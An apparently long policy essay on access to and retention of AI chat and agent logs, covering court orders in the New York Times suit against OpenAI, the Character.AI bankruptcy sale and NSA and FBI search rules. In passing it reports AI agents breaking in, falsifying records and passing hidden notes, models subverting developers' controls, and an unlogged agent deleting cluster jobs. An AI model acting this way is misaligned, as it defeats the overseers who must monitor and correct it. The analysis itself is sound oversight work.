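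Suppose a chief executive asks an agent to work out which directors might vote to dismiss him and to search company messages for something to use against them. Software flags the request, and a security employee opens it. That employee reports, through one or two managers, to the chief executive, who can also change what the software flags and how long the company keeps the record. An audit trail would show that the employee had opened the request, which in this case could put the employee at risk. Someone the chief executive cannot dismiss must be able to open the log without asking him if it is to be a check on him.

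Current arrangements do not go that far. OpenAI's new alerts go to its own security and research staff. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research's team will examine whether models, not the people using them, try to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. Some use may leave no record, as when an Anthropic employee's unlogged agent set off the deletion of jobs on a computing cluster.

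A board committee is the obvious candidate for an outside reader, and OpenAI already has one that will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. But boards can be weak. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, and within a week he was back and most of them were gone. Charnock and colleagues suggest that, as embedded assessments mature, particularly serious concerns should go to a government body if the company's own oversight fails. That would protect against a captured board, but it wouldn't help if the government were part of the plot.

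Employees have reason to worry about such logs too. Someone may have asked a company model about a pregnancy, a grievance against a manager or how to report wrongdoing to a regulator. Management could also search the logs to find out who had spoken to a journalist. An outside reader should therefore be able to open records of particular events, such as someone disabling the logging or running a powerful model without its safeguards, but should have to state a reason for opening anything else. Management's access should be at least as restricted.

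### Reporting deadlines and deletion dates

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours from when the company determines that an incident has occurred. A company that deletes records 30 days after they are created may no longer have the ones it needs for such a report, because it may not discover the incident until months later.

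If 20 July counts as the date of discovery, a 72-hour report on the break-in would have been due on 23 July, a week before METR and Redwood began their first visit. A 15-day report would have been due on 4 August, when the two organizations had transcripts covering only about 30% of the activity. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before either deadline, but a report made that early can contain little more than the fact that something has happened. It took almost another month to establish the motive and the falsification of records.

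If OpenAI had deleted its agents' records after 30 days, as Anthropic normally does with unflagged customer traffic on its strongest models, the transcripts from 8 to 13 July would have disappeared between 7 and 12 August, just before the third visit. OpenAI would no doubt have stopped the deletions once it knew of the incident, but stopping them on 20 July would have saved only records less than 30 days old. The records of agents first leaving one another notes in May would already have been gone.

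The July break-in might not have been reportable in California. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. A company would need the model's trajectories and reasoning to decide whether a case met that description.

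SB 53 requires a developer that redacts its published safety documents to keep the unredacted version for five years, but it sets no such period for agent trajectories. A developer could therefore send California a short incident report on time after deleting the records an investigator would need to check it. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, includes logging duties for high-risk systems.

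## Court orders and a bankruptcy that reached stored chats

A judge can overrule a company's decisions about how long to keep its logs and which employees may open them. Federal judges in New York have overruled both kinds of decision in the copyright suit that the *New York Times* filed against OpenAI in December 2023. The newspaper alleges that OpenAI copied its articles to train its models. It also alleges that ChatGPT reproduces the articles for people who have not paid to read them, and this allegation made users' chats evidence in the case.

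### Chats that users had deleted

In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep every chat. The *Times* and other news organizations asked again in May, accusing OpenAI of destroying evidence. On 13 May Wang ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete and store them separately. The order covered chats users had chosen to delete as well as API logs that normally expire after 30 days.

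Suppose the woman who asked about her mother's heart pills had used ChatGPT in June 2025 and deleted the chat that evening. The chat would have disappeared from her history, but OpenAI would have kept a copy for the lawsuit.

In an *Order* of 16 May, Wang (2025) illustrated her concern with a hypothetical user who gets around the newspaper's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the case and asks OpenAI to delete everything. OpenAI replied in its objection of 3 June that nobody had produced evidence of such users and that it already kept tens of billions of other chats. It added that the theory did not apply to API customers, who couldn't delete individual logs to hide evidence. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete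 chats because they were infringing copyright.

The effect of the deletions depends on how much more often users deleted chats that reproduced an article than ordinary chats. If users deleted 10% of ordinary chats and 20% of chats that reproduced an article, a sample of the remaining chats would understate the rate of copying by about 11%, which would hardly change the case. If they deleted 90% of the chats that reproduced an article and still 10% of ordinary chats, the sample would understate the rate by about 89%.

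OpenAI could have tested this with a sample instead of keeping everything. The news organizations and their expert estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of chats involved their content. At the higher rate, a random sample of one million chats due for deletion would contain about 60 relevant ones, enough to reveal a large difference from the retained chats. On 27 May Wang endorsed OpenAI's proposal to compare deleted and retained chats by sampling, but she left the full order in force while the two sides worked out the details.

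OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved on 9 October. *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, by Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, explains that OpenAI still had to hold the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The company also had to keep preserving chats from accounts named in the agreement.

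### OpenAI's lock and the customers outside it

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company stores the preserved chats in a separate secure system under a legal hold. Only a small, audited legal and security team can open them, and only to meet legal obligations. OpenAI lets staff read ordinary consumer chats for several other reasons, including fixing faults, so deleted chats in this system are better protected from employees than chats that users kept.

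OpenAI could restrict its employees' access to the preserved chats indefinitely, but it could not refuse a judge who ordered it to hand them over. It could only ask the court not to demand them. In October 2025, the company promised that it would not turn the chats over to the *Times* or the court "at this time".

The order did not affect API customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because it required OpenAI to stop deleting logs, not to start recording them, and OpenAI had no logs of these customers' conversations. OpenAI did store ChatGPT Enterprise customers' chats, but Wang clarified at the May hearing that her order excluded them.

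Newer ZDR arrangements may offer less protection. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the insurance company in the earlier example must keep selected exchanges in its own cloud storage for 30 days. OpenAI would have no copy to surrender, but someone suing the insurer could ask a judge to stop it from deleting the stored exchanges.

### Twenty million chats for the plaintiffs' lawyers

OpenAI had to hand over chats it had kept in the normal course of business, before any order required it to, rather than the deleted chats it had locked away. The news organizations first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and then settled for OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes the 20 million as a random selection of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024.

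OpenAI expected to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats. In October 2025 the news organizations demanded the whole sample, and Wang agreed in a second *Order* dated 7 November. She found that OpenAI had not explained why users needed more protection than the removal of identifying details and the existing protective order, which restricts how the parties may use evidence. She also pointed to a music publishers' case in which Anthropic had to hand over a sample of five million records. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had offered its whole sample voluntarily. If so, Anthropic's concession contributed to the order to hand over OpenAI users' chats.

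The news organizations' estimate implies that only 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million chats involved their content. In its December brief, OpenAI proposed finding these by using search terms and matching strings of words, and summarizing what people did in the rest by broad category. Wang considered the other chats relevant too, because OpenAI's defence depends partly on how people normally use ChatGPT. A search for matching words could also miss a close paraphrase. But an independent expert could have run the searches inside OpenAI's systems and released only the chats that mattered, so the plaintiffs would not have had to trust OpenAI's results.

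Stein affirmed Wang's decision on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that her rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". That standard did not require him to decide whether he would have chosen the narrower search himself. According to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026), he distinguished chats users had voluntarily given OpenAI from phone calls investigators had secretly wiretapped. The distinction is fair, but users who gave OpenAI their chats had not chosen to share them with a newspaper's lawyers.

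OpenAI also complained of unequal treatment. Wang had refused to make the *Times* hand over its employees' chats with a tool built on OpenAI's models, after the newspaper invoked the privilege that protects journalists' work. As a party to the case, the *Times* had lawyers to defend its chats. OpenAI argued on behalf of the people who wrote the 20 million chats, who had no lawyers in the case, but it also had its own reasons to keep the evidence from its opponents.

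In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter to prevent the reproduction of protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). On 9 July, the News Plaintiffs (2026), as the news organizations call themselves in court, asked for sanctions. They allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, continued deleting after the May 2025 order, and hid its ability to search its logs. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats and to tell the jury about the deletions. In 2025, OpenAI denied under oath that it had deleted data in response to the lawsuit.

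### What remains after the names are gone

OpenAI ran the 20 million chats through software that removed names, contact details, numeric identifiers and passwords. The company has argued that this leaves a great deal of private material in the chats, such as a user's finances, immigration status or trading strategy. It had an obvious interest in emphasizing this weakness, but it is correct, because details that identify nobody on their own can identify someone when combined.

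Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about leaving her husband, and the chat shows that she lives in a particular town of 5,000 adults, teaches at a school and has twins. If one adult in 50 is a teacher, one in 50 has twins, and the two traits are unrelated, about two adults in the town fit that description. A neighbour who read the chat could probably tell which of them wrote it.

*Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a commentary on the November order, calls the anonymization nonsense because researchers have repeatedly linked supposedly anonymous data to individuals. In a famous example from 2006, AOL published about 20 million search queries with the users' names replaced by numbers, and *Times* reporters used them to find a 62-year-old widow in Georgia.

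The ChatGPT sample poses less risk than AOL's release for two reasons. AOL grouped all of a person's searches under one number, which let the reporters piece together her life. If ChatGPT users had 20 billion chats in the sampled period, the sample would contain one in a thousand, so someone with 500 chats would probably have none in it. A single long chat can still contain a life story. AOL also published its data to everyone, while only the plaintiffs' outside lawyers and their technical consultants could see the *Times* sample. Wang later extended access to the legal team for authors suing OpenAI.

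No one will read most of these chats. At one minute each, reading all 20 million would take one person about 167 working years, so the lawyers have to rely on software to find the ones they want. The greater danger is that someone steals or leaks a copy. The lawyers had already viewed OpenAI's training data in a tightly controlled room in San Francisco, and OpenAI said it would push for them to view the chats only in a secure environment too. In their July brief, the plaintiffs refer to time spent reviewing output in this "sandbox", which suggests that OpenAI succeeded at least in part.

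The plaintiffs complain that OpenAI removed so much that the logs became "unusable". Both sides could be right, because software that deletes every name might make a passage copied from a news article harder to recognize while leaving a user's account of her divorce intact.

### Police warrants and legal privilege

A warrant can also override a company's access rule. In a federal case in Maine that became public in October 2025, Homeland Security investigators were chatting undercover with the suspected administrator of child abuse websites when he mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts. They obtained a warrant for OpenAI's records on the account used for those prompts, although other details he had given them also led them to a suspect.

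Police usually ask for the records of a known suspect, but here they had the words and asked who had written them. Unless investigators can supply an account name or an exact time, a company can answer such a request only by searching many users' chats. An unusual prompt may match one account, but a question about a dangerous dose of heart pills could match thousands of carers and nurses. Before approving a search, a judge should therefore ask how many people it is likely to identify. OpenAI's published count of government requests does not list searches of this kind separately.

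Courts have also had to decide whether chats about a legal case are privileged, meaning that the other side cannot force their disclosure. In *United States v. Heppner*, a finance executive facing fraud charges had used Claude to write reports about his defence and later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents seized copies when they searched his home. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that the reports were not privileged. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner's lawyers had not asked Heppner to use it.

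Rakoff also relied on Anthropic's privacy policy, which allowed the company to collect users' prompts and disclose data to the authorities. He reasoned that users who had accepted those terms could not reasonably expect confidentiality. A company's access rule can therefore affect a user's rights in court even if no employee ever opens the chat. Stricter terms might have weakened this part of the ruling, but not the others. Deleting Anthropic's copies of the chats would have made no difference because the agents found Heppner's own copies.

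A federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result the same month in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employment case. The plaintiff had no lawyer and had used ChatGPT to prepare her case. The judge refused to make her disclose that material, treating the chatbot as a tool for her own legal work. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because someone who represents herself does the work a lawyer would otherwise do.

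Sam Altman has called for a legal privilege for conversations with AI, similar to the protection for talks with a doctor or lawyer. Unlike a company's policy, such a privilege would bind judges. But doctors and lawyers have professional duties that a chatbot lacks, and a broad privilege could help an AI company keep damaging evidence out of court. Giving the privilege to the user, who could waive it, would reduce that risk.

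### Character.AI's chats in a bankruptcy sale

A new owner can change the rules for stored chats without any dispute over evidence. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It sought to sell its business, including users' accounts and chats.

Within days, state attorneys general asked the bankruptcy judge to address privacy and the protection of minors before any sale, according to Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*. In November, Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's draft sale contract contained none of the nine conditions the attorneys general had set.

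By late November, 42 attorneys general were opposing the sale. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The chats included sexual conversations and talks with "therapist" characters about self-harm and eating disorders. The sale also included users' internet addresses and the risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to users it had flagged. Scores that a company might calculate to protect suicidal teenagers can therefore be sold in its bankruptcy.

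The leading bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it. Character.AI later disclosed that a New York investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind the bid. Smirks and Pangs won the platform at auction with an offer of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI denies that the deal is a sale to a data buyer, saying the new owner will keep the service running and users will keep their chat histories. The bankruptcy court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete it around 31 December.

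The signed contract of 16 November gave users little protection. In *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, Rijo (2026) explains that Character.AI's promises to the buyer about user consent, age checks and regulators would expire when the sale closed. The buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules for the period after that. The contract also called for a court order that would let the chats be transferred without further consent and protect the buyer from claims over past conversations. The attorneys general objected that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data.

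| Promise or rule | Where it comes from | Effect on the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI does not sell personal information for money | Its privacy policy | None under the November contract, according to the states |
| Statements about consent and age checks | The November contract | Expire at closing |
| No transfer of under-18 accounts or their data | Terms of the sale, as announced on 2 December | Limits what the buyer receives |
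| "High safety and privacy standards" will continue | Character.AI's announcement | A stated commitment; the announcement gives no way to enforce it |
| Privacy and consumer protection law | Statute | Still applies, though the parties may dispute how |

Excluding minors is the clearest improvement on the November terms. But the exclusion depends on Character.AI knowing users' ages, so a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 might be included. The announcement also leaves unclear whether the exclusion covers someone who confided in a character at 16 and has since turned 18.

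A US bankruptcy judge can approve a sale that would break the company's privacy policy after appointing a privacy ombudsman to advise the court, provided nobody shows that the sale would violate other laws. Those laws may give users more lasting protection than the policy does. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset*, a law firm's guide to AI bankruptcies, warns that a sale may not override European or Californian privacy law. The judge could also require the buyer to accept the old policy as a condition of approval, but the November contract ruled out imposing duties the buyer had not agreed to.

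### Evidence that deletion would destroy

An access rule binds only a company's employees and contractors, and anyone else who has agreed to follow it. A buyer can replace it unless the sale terms or the law prevent this. Someone worried mainly about curious employees can reasonably accept long retention with strict access rules, but those rules offer much less protection than deletion in a divorce case, a prosecution or a chatbot company's bankruptcy.

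Courts and regulators have a strong argument against letting AI companies delete whatever their policies call temporary, because a company could then routinely destroy evidence against itself. The families suing over the Tumbler Ridge shooting need to know what ChatGPT told the shooter, and the *Times* cannot prove what ChatGPT reproduced for ordinary users without some record of its answers. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* notes allegations that Character.AI's chatbots encouraged sexual conversations and discussions of self-harm with minors. The chats that most need protection from a buyer may also be the best evidence of what happened to those children.

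Courts may need some records as evidence, but they rarely need to have everyone's kept or let the opposing side read them all. A judge can order a company to preserve the accounts in dispute and a random sample of the rest, and can appoint an independent expert to search them. For Character.AI, the court could place the under-18 chats with a custodian who has no stake in the business and would open them only for a claim involving a particular child or for a regulator with a court order. It could also set a date for deleting any chats nobody has requested by then. In a bankruptcy, paying the custodian would leave less money for creditors.

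## The US phone records programme and its rules for searching

For more than a decade the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of most Americans' phone calls and relied on rules about searching those records to protect the people whose calls they covered. The programme is the most thorough known test of the idea that an organization can keep nearly everything if it restricts who looks and why. Collection began in October 2001 on the president's authority. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges meet in secret, approved it under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The public learned of the programme in June 2013 from documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked.

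Each record contained the two phone numbers and the date, time and length of the call, but no names and nothing the callers said. The NSA kept the records for five years. The fullest public account is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent government agency whose members could read the classified files.

### Approving a search

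Suppose one intelligence report shows that a man has exchanged emails with a known terrorist about an attack, and another gives his phone number. An NSA analyst wants to know whom he calls.

The analyst first had to write down facts that created a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was associated with a terrorist group named in the court's order. This is a lower standard than the probable cause police need for a search warrant. If an American used the number, the suspicion could not rest solely on activity the First Amendment protects, such as attending a mosque or a rally. One of 22 designated NSA officials then decided whether to approve the number. Approval lasted a year, or six months for an American's number.

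With approval, the analyst could use contact chaining, which meant finding the numbers that had been in contact with the first one, then the numbers in contact with those, and then repeating the step once more. The software blocked searches from unapproved numbers and any fourth step, and it logged the search for auditors. At least once every 90 days, lawyers from the Justice Department and the NSA reviewed a sample of the written reasons.

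This was an access warrant, but the official who granted it worked for the same agency as the analyst, and no judge saw the individual request.

### From one number to a million

If every number has 100 contacts and none overlap, the first step reaches 100 numbers, the second 10,000 and the third a million. The official had judged only the starting number suspicious. The analyst could see the complete calling records of every number in the first two steps, and the calls that linked them to the million numbers in the third.

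Real contacts overlap, because people's friends also call one another. PCLOB used a lower figure of 75 contacts each and still calculated that one search would reach more than 420,000 numbers. The NSA approved about 300 numbers for searching in 2012. At 420,000 numbers per search, that year's searches would have reached more than 120 million numbers.

From late 2012 the court let the NSA run these searches automatically and put the results in a second database, the "corporate store". Analysts could search it for any number, including an American's, if they had a valid foreign intelligence purpose. They did not have to suspect the number or get an official's approval, and the court's orders required no audit trail and set no deletion date. A person's records could therefore move from the restricted database to this less restricted one because a chain of three calls linked that person to a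 suspect.

The Board recommended cutting the chain to two steps, which would reduce the reach of an approval by 99% in the simple example. It also wanted analysts to show grounds for suspicion before searching the corporate store.

### The alert list

In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers learned that NSA software had been searching the phone records every day without following the rules. The agency kept an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its analysts. The software compared incoming records from the phone companies with the list and alerted analysts to any match. Officials had approved only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list.

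The NSA had told the court that every foreign number on the list met the standard. In its *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009), the Justice Department admitted that this was inaccurate. The NSA said its staff had understood the rules to cover only "archived" data, not records still on their way into the database. Judge Reggie Walton replied that this interpretation "strains credulity", because the NSA decided when to archive a record and so could have made the rule optional.

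The NSA's director also reported that no single person had understood the whole technical system. In August 2008 the agency's lawyers reissued careful guidance to staff on how to judge suspicion, *Assessments of Reasonable Articulable Suspicion* (2008). At the time, the agency was still using its alert list to compare thousands of numbers that nobody had assessed for suspicion.

People broke the rules too. Thirty-one analysts searched the records using 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers over five days in April 2008, without knowing that they were searching the restricted database. The NSA retrained them and changed the software so that analysts had to switch on access deliberately. Two analysts then searched for another 280 unapproved numbers. In February 2009 the NSA found a second automated tool that had been searching the records since 2006.

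In an order of 2 March, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) concluded that the NSA had violated the search rules so often that the rules had "never functioned effectively". Judge Walton let the NSA keep collecting records but required it to get the court's approval for each phone number it used to search them for intelligence. The NSA could search without prior approval if someone's life was in imminent danger, provided the government told the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day. In September, after the NSA had reviewed its whole system, Walton let its officials approve searches again under more detailed rules.

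The harm may have been limited. The alert list did not build contact chains for unapproved numbers, and the NSA said that none of its 275 intelligence reports came from searching for an unapproved number. PCLOB found no intentional abuse of these records, although NSA analysts have used other systems to spy on their romantic partners. Rachel Brand, a PCLOB member who dissented from its main recommendation, pointed out that the government had discovered and reported the violations itself, years before Snowden's leaks. But the court had relied on false descriptions for more than two years and had few ways to check them.

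### Twelve claimed successes

After the leak, intelligence agencies listed 12 terrorism cases in which the phone records had helped. PCLOB examined each one and asked whether investigators could have got the same result by requesting particular records from phone companies.

In five cases the records suggested that a foreign plot had no link to the United States, which saved investigators time. In the other seven they added or confirmed details, but the FBI had nearly always obtained the same information independently. One of the seven was the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, which the NSA discovered by monitoring emails. The phone records supplied only a previously unknown phone number for a conspirator the FBI had already identified.

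The programme arguably led to an unknown suspect in only one case, that of Basaaly Moalin of San Diego. In 2007 the NSA found an indirect link between his number and one in Somalia, and the FBI reopened an old investigation of him. A jury convicted him in 2013 of sending money to the armed group al-Shabaab, not of planning an attack. The Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway, because his number had already come up in other investigations. It knew of no case in which the programme had directly helped discover or stop a terrorist plot.

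Brand objected that this was the wrong test for a programme that was more like insurance. She argued that its main benefit was that the records would be ready at once if a large attack was imminent. She and other defenders cited Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers of 11 September 2001, who had phoned a terrorist safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The NSA listened to the calls but did not know where he was. The majority answered that the agency knew the Yemeni number and could have asked US phone companies who had called it.

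That answer is convincing, but the majority's plan for the government to stop holding everyone's records still depended on the phone companies keeping them. Federal rules required the companies to keep certain call records for 18 months, and some kept them longer.

The members also disagreed about whether good search rules could make the collection acceptable. Brand considered the intrusion small because no person ever saw the overwhelming majority of records. Most members thought that strict rules, even if consistently followed, could not remove the harm, because a future government might loosen them and people who knew about the database might avoid sensitive calls. They recommended ending the programme, which they also considered unlawful.

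### Records left with the phone companies

In January 2014 President Barack Obama limited contact chains to two steps and asked for a judge to approve each number before a search, except in an emergency. The court adopted both changes the next month. In June 2015 Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the bulk collection that November.

| Period | Who approved a number | Steps | Where the full records were |
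|---|---|---|---|
| May 2006 – March 2009 | NSA officials | 3 | NSA |
| March – September 2009 | The court | 3 | NSA |
| September 2009 – early 2014 | NSA officials | 3 | NSA |
| Early 2014 – November 2015 | The court | 2 | NSA |
| November 2015 – 2019 | The court | 2 | Phone companies |

Under the new law, the phone companies kept the records. If the court approved a number, a company sent the NSA the records of that number's calls. The NSA used them to work out whose records to request next, and stored what it received. Congress followed the Board's advice not to make the companies keep records for longer.

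The NSA received far more data than a simple calculation suggests. If each phone number has 100 contacts, two steps from one starting number reach 10,000 numbers. In its 2020 report on the new system, PCLOB found that 14 court orders in a single year brought in 434 million records, including some duplicates, on more than 19 million phone numbers, or about 1.4 million numbers per order.

Phone numbers that very many people call probably explain much of the difference. Suppose 99 of a suspect's 100 contacts are ordinary people with 100 contacts each, and the other is an airline's booking line that 500,000 people have called. The second step then reaches about 510,000 numbers, nearly all of them through the airline, so limiting the number of steps doesn't reliably limit how many people a search reaches. The NSA had filtered some high-volume numbers out of its old database for this reason.

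The new arrangement also added a source of error. From 2016 the NSA repeatedly found that phone companies had sent it wrong data. Its systems had used some of the wrong numbers from the first step to request records in the second, so they collected records about people with no connection to the suspect. According to FCW's *'Technical irregularities' plagued contact chaining at NSA* (2019), the agency had collected hundreds of millions of records without authorization. It deleted its records in 2018 and started collecting again, but the errors returned. In early 2019 it suspended the programme and deleted the new records too. The programme's legal authority lapsed in March 2020.

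PCLOB found no deliberate abuse in these years either. The programme had cost more than $100 million. Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*, writes that the NSA produced 15 intelligence reports from the records, and that two of them gave the FBI information it did not already have. One led the FBI to check a person and take no further action, and the other led to an investigation.

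The search rules had become stricter than in 2006, with court approval of the first number and a limit of two steps from it. These rules protected people from a badly chosen first number, but the judge who approved it could not know that a phone company would supply the wrong data for the next step.

### FBI searches under Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act raises the same problem with more revealing data. US agencies can use it to make American companies hand over the emails, calls and messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. The agencies also collect these foreigners' communications with Americans, and the FBI can search the collection for an American's name, phone number or email address. The surveillance court approves the search rules each year, but not the individual searches.

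The rules required a search to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. A court opinion that the government released in 2023 described more than 278,000 searches in which FBI staff broke these rules, including searches for people arrested during the racial justice protests of 2020 and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

One cause was that FBI software searched the Section 702 data by default, so staff looking for other data could search it by accident. In 2021 the FBI began requiring staff to select this data deliberately, and to get a lawyer's approval before searching for 100 or more terms together. Staff also had to give a written reason before opening the contents of results about an American. In April 2024 Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve nearly every search for an American in advance.

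The Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes the number of FBI searches for Americans each year.

| 12 months to November | Searches for Americans (approx.) | Main changes to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 853,000 | None |
| 2021 | 2,965,000 | Deliberate selection and lawyers' approval, from mid-year |
| 2022 | 119,000 | First full year of these rules and of written reasons |
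| 2023 | 57,000 | Further training and discipline |
| 2024 | 5,500 | Approval by a supervisor or lawyer, from April |

The fall is too large to be an accident, but several changes overlapped, so it is impossible to tell from the figures how much each contributed. The 2021 total was unusually high, and more than half of it came from an effort to find possible victims of one foreign hacking campaign. Even excluding those searches, the count fell by more than 80% the next year. Agents might have skipped some useful searches to avoid the paperwork.

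The later figures may also be too low. In 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general described an FBI filter that let staff pick out particular people's messages without the system recording a search. As with the NSA's alert list, whether the rule applied depended on what the software counted as a search.

### The warrant dispute and the lapse of Section 702

Civil liberties groups want a judge to approve any search for an American, as a judge would if the police wanted the same person's emails from the provider. In *The 702 Ultimatum* (2026), Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation argues that the law should be renewed only with a warrant rule. The House of Representatives rejected such a rule in a 212–212 tie in April 2024.

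Officials object that agents usually search early, before they have probable cause, so the rule would forbid most searches instead of subjecting them to supervision. They add that agents run many searches to find victims the FBI wants to warn. Supporters would exempt emergencies and people who consent. These exemptions should cover many victims, but not those the FBI has yet to identify.

A practical objection to requiring court approval for each search is now much weaker. Three million searches a year would mean more than 8,000 applications a day, but 5,500 would mean about 15. A judge could also apply a lower standard than probable cause, as the surveillance court did for phone records from 2014. That would answer much of the officials' objection while taking the decision away from the FBI. In 2023 the Board's majority proposed a similar form of court approval.

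Congress has not agreed on a long-term extension of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). In April 2026, extensions of five years and 18 months failed because of Republican defections (Michigan Public, 2026). The House then voted 235 to 191 for a three-year extension without a warrant rule (Nextgov, *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension*, 2026). The bill would have increased criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to provide written statements about searches for Americans (ABC News, 2026). Congress passed only a 45-day extension, after Senator Ron Wyden obtained a promise that the government would declassify a secret court opinion.

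Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continued. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that the court had approved a one-year certification in March, and the law allows collection until that certification expires. In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore Section 702, and some members want to do so through the annual defence bill. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026), Baratta argues that these members want to act before January, when a new Democratic majority that would probably reform the law takes over. By mid-November nobody had settled whether the bill would include the restoration.

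### Search rules for an AI company's logs

An NSA analyst had to start with a suspicious number, and the agency said it did not search the phone records for patterns. AI companies instead use software to scan everyone's conversations for signs of misuse. They could not do this if they needed grounds for suspicion before scanning, but they could still require such grounds before a person reads a conversation.

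The company would then have to define "search" carefully. A promise that no employee can read a conversation without approval would not cover an employee who asks a model to summarize it or filters a thousand conversations by topic. Similar gaps in the rules left out the NSA's alert list and the FBI's filter. A safer rule would cover any process that gives a person information about an identifiable user, and would require engineers to register each new tool before it accesses the logs.

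One approval can open many people's AI logs, as happened with phone records. Suppose an investigator gets permission to open a flagged account and every account that has shared an internet address with it. If the user once connected through a university's network, the permission might cover 20,000 students. The person approving the request should see how many accounts it would open, and should approve each further step separately. Software could first compare dates and technical details without showing anyone the conversations.

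The rules also have to cover copies, so that anyone who opens a copy needs approval if the original required it. Phone records lost most of their protection when they entered the corporate store. In an AI company, the equivalent might be a folder of flagged chats that engineers use to test a new classifier, or a summary in an investigator's notes.

Requiring an outsider to approve searches in advance is realistic only late in the process. The NSA approved about 300 numbers in 2012, few enough for a judge to consider each one. In the worked example for the Tumbler Ridge case, a chatbot company's software flagged about a million people. A court couldn't review them all, but it could review the few accounts where investigators wanted to open months of unflagged conversations. For routine flags, the FBI's experience suggests that requiring a written reason and keeping private data closed by default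 may prevent many needless searches with little extra work.

The phone programme's poor results are much weaker evidence against keeping AI logs than against keeping phone records. A phone record shows that two people spoke, and investigators have to guess why, whereas a log of someone using Claude to write extortion software contains the misuse itself. Because chat logs record what people wrote, they can also do more harm than a list of calls if they are stolen or misused. AI companies could still copy the Board's method by letting an outsider with access to the files check each claimed success and ask whether live screening or keeping logs for less time would have been enough.

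A company also has less power over the people it watches than a government does. It cannot arrest or prosecute anyone, and a user can usually go to a competitor. But it can close an account that someone's business depends on, and it can report users to authorities who can arrest and prosecute them. The Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody after such a report.

The NSA answered to a court that could halt its searches. In March 2009 Judge Walton let the agency keep the records but took away its freedom to search them. The NSA had to report violations to him, and its officials signed regular reports under penalty of perjury. No court routinely supervises an AI company's searches of its own logs, and Anthropic could change its published grounds for reading customers' text within weeks. A company could give an outside body similar authority by contract, including the power to suspend staff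 access while the logs remain in place. That body would need its own engineers to inspect the software, because Walton's court had to rely on the NSA's descriptions, which were wrong for more than two years.

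## European court rulings that treat storage and access as two intrusions

When a European country orders phone companies to keep records of everyone's calls, judges treat the storage and any later police access as separate intrusions on privacy, and the government has to justify both. Strict search rules like those for the US phone records would therefore help justify only the access. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), has ruled that such rules cannot make up for storing data about everyone without good reason.

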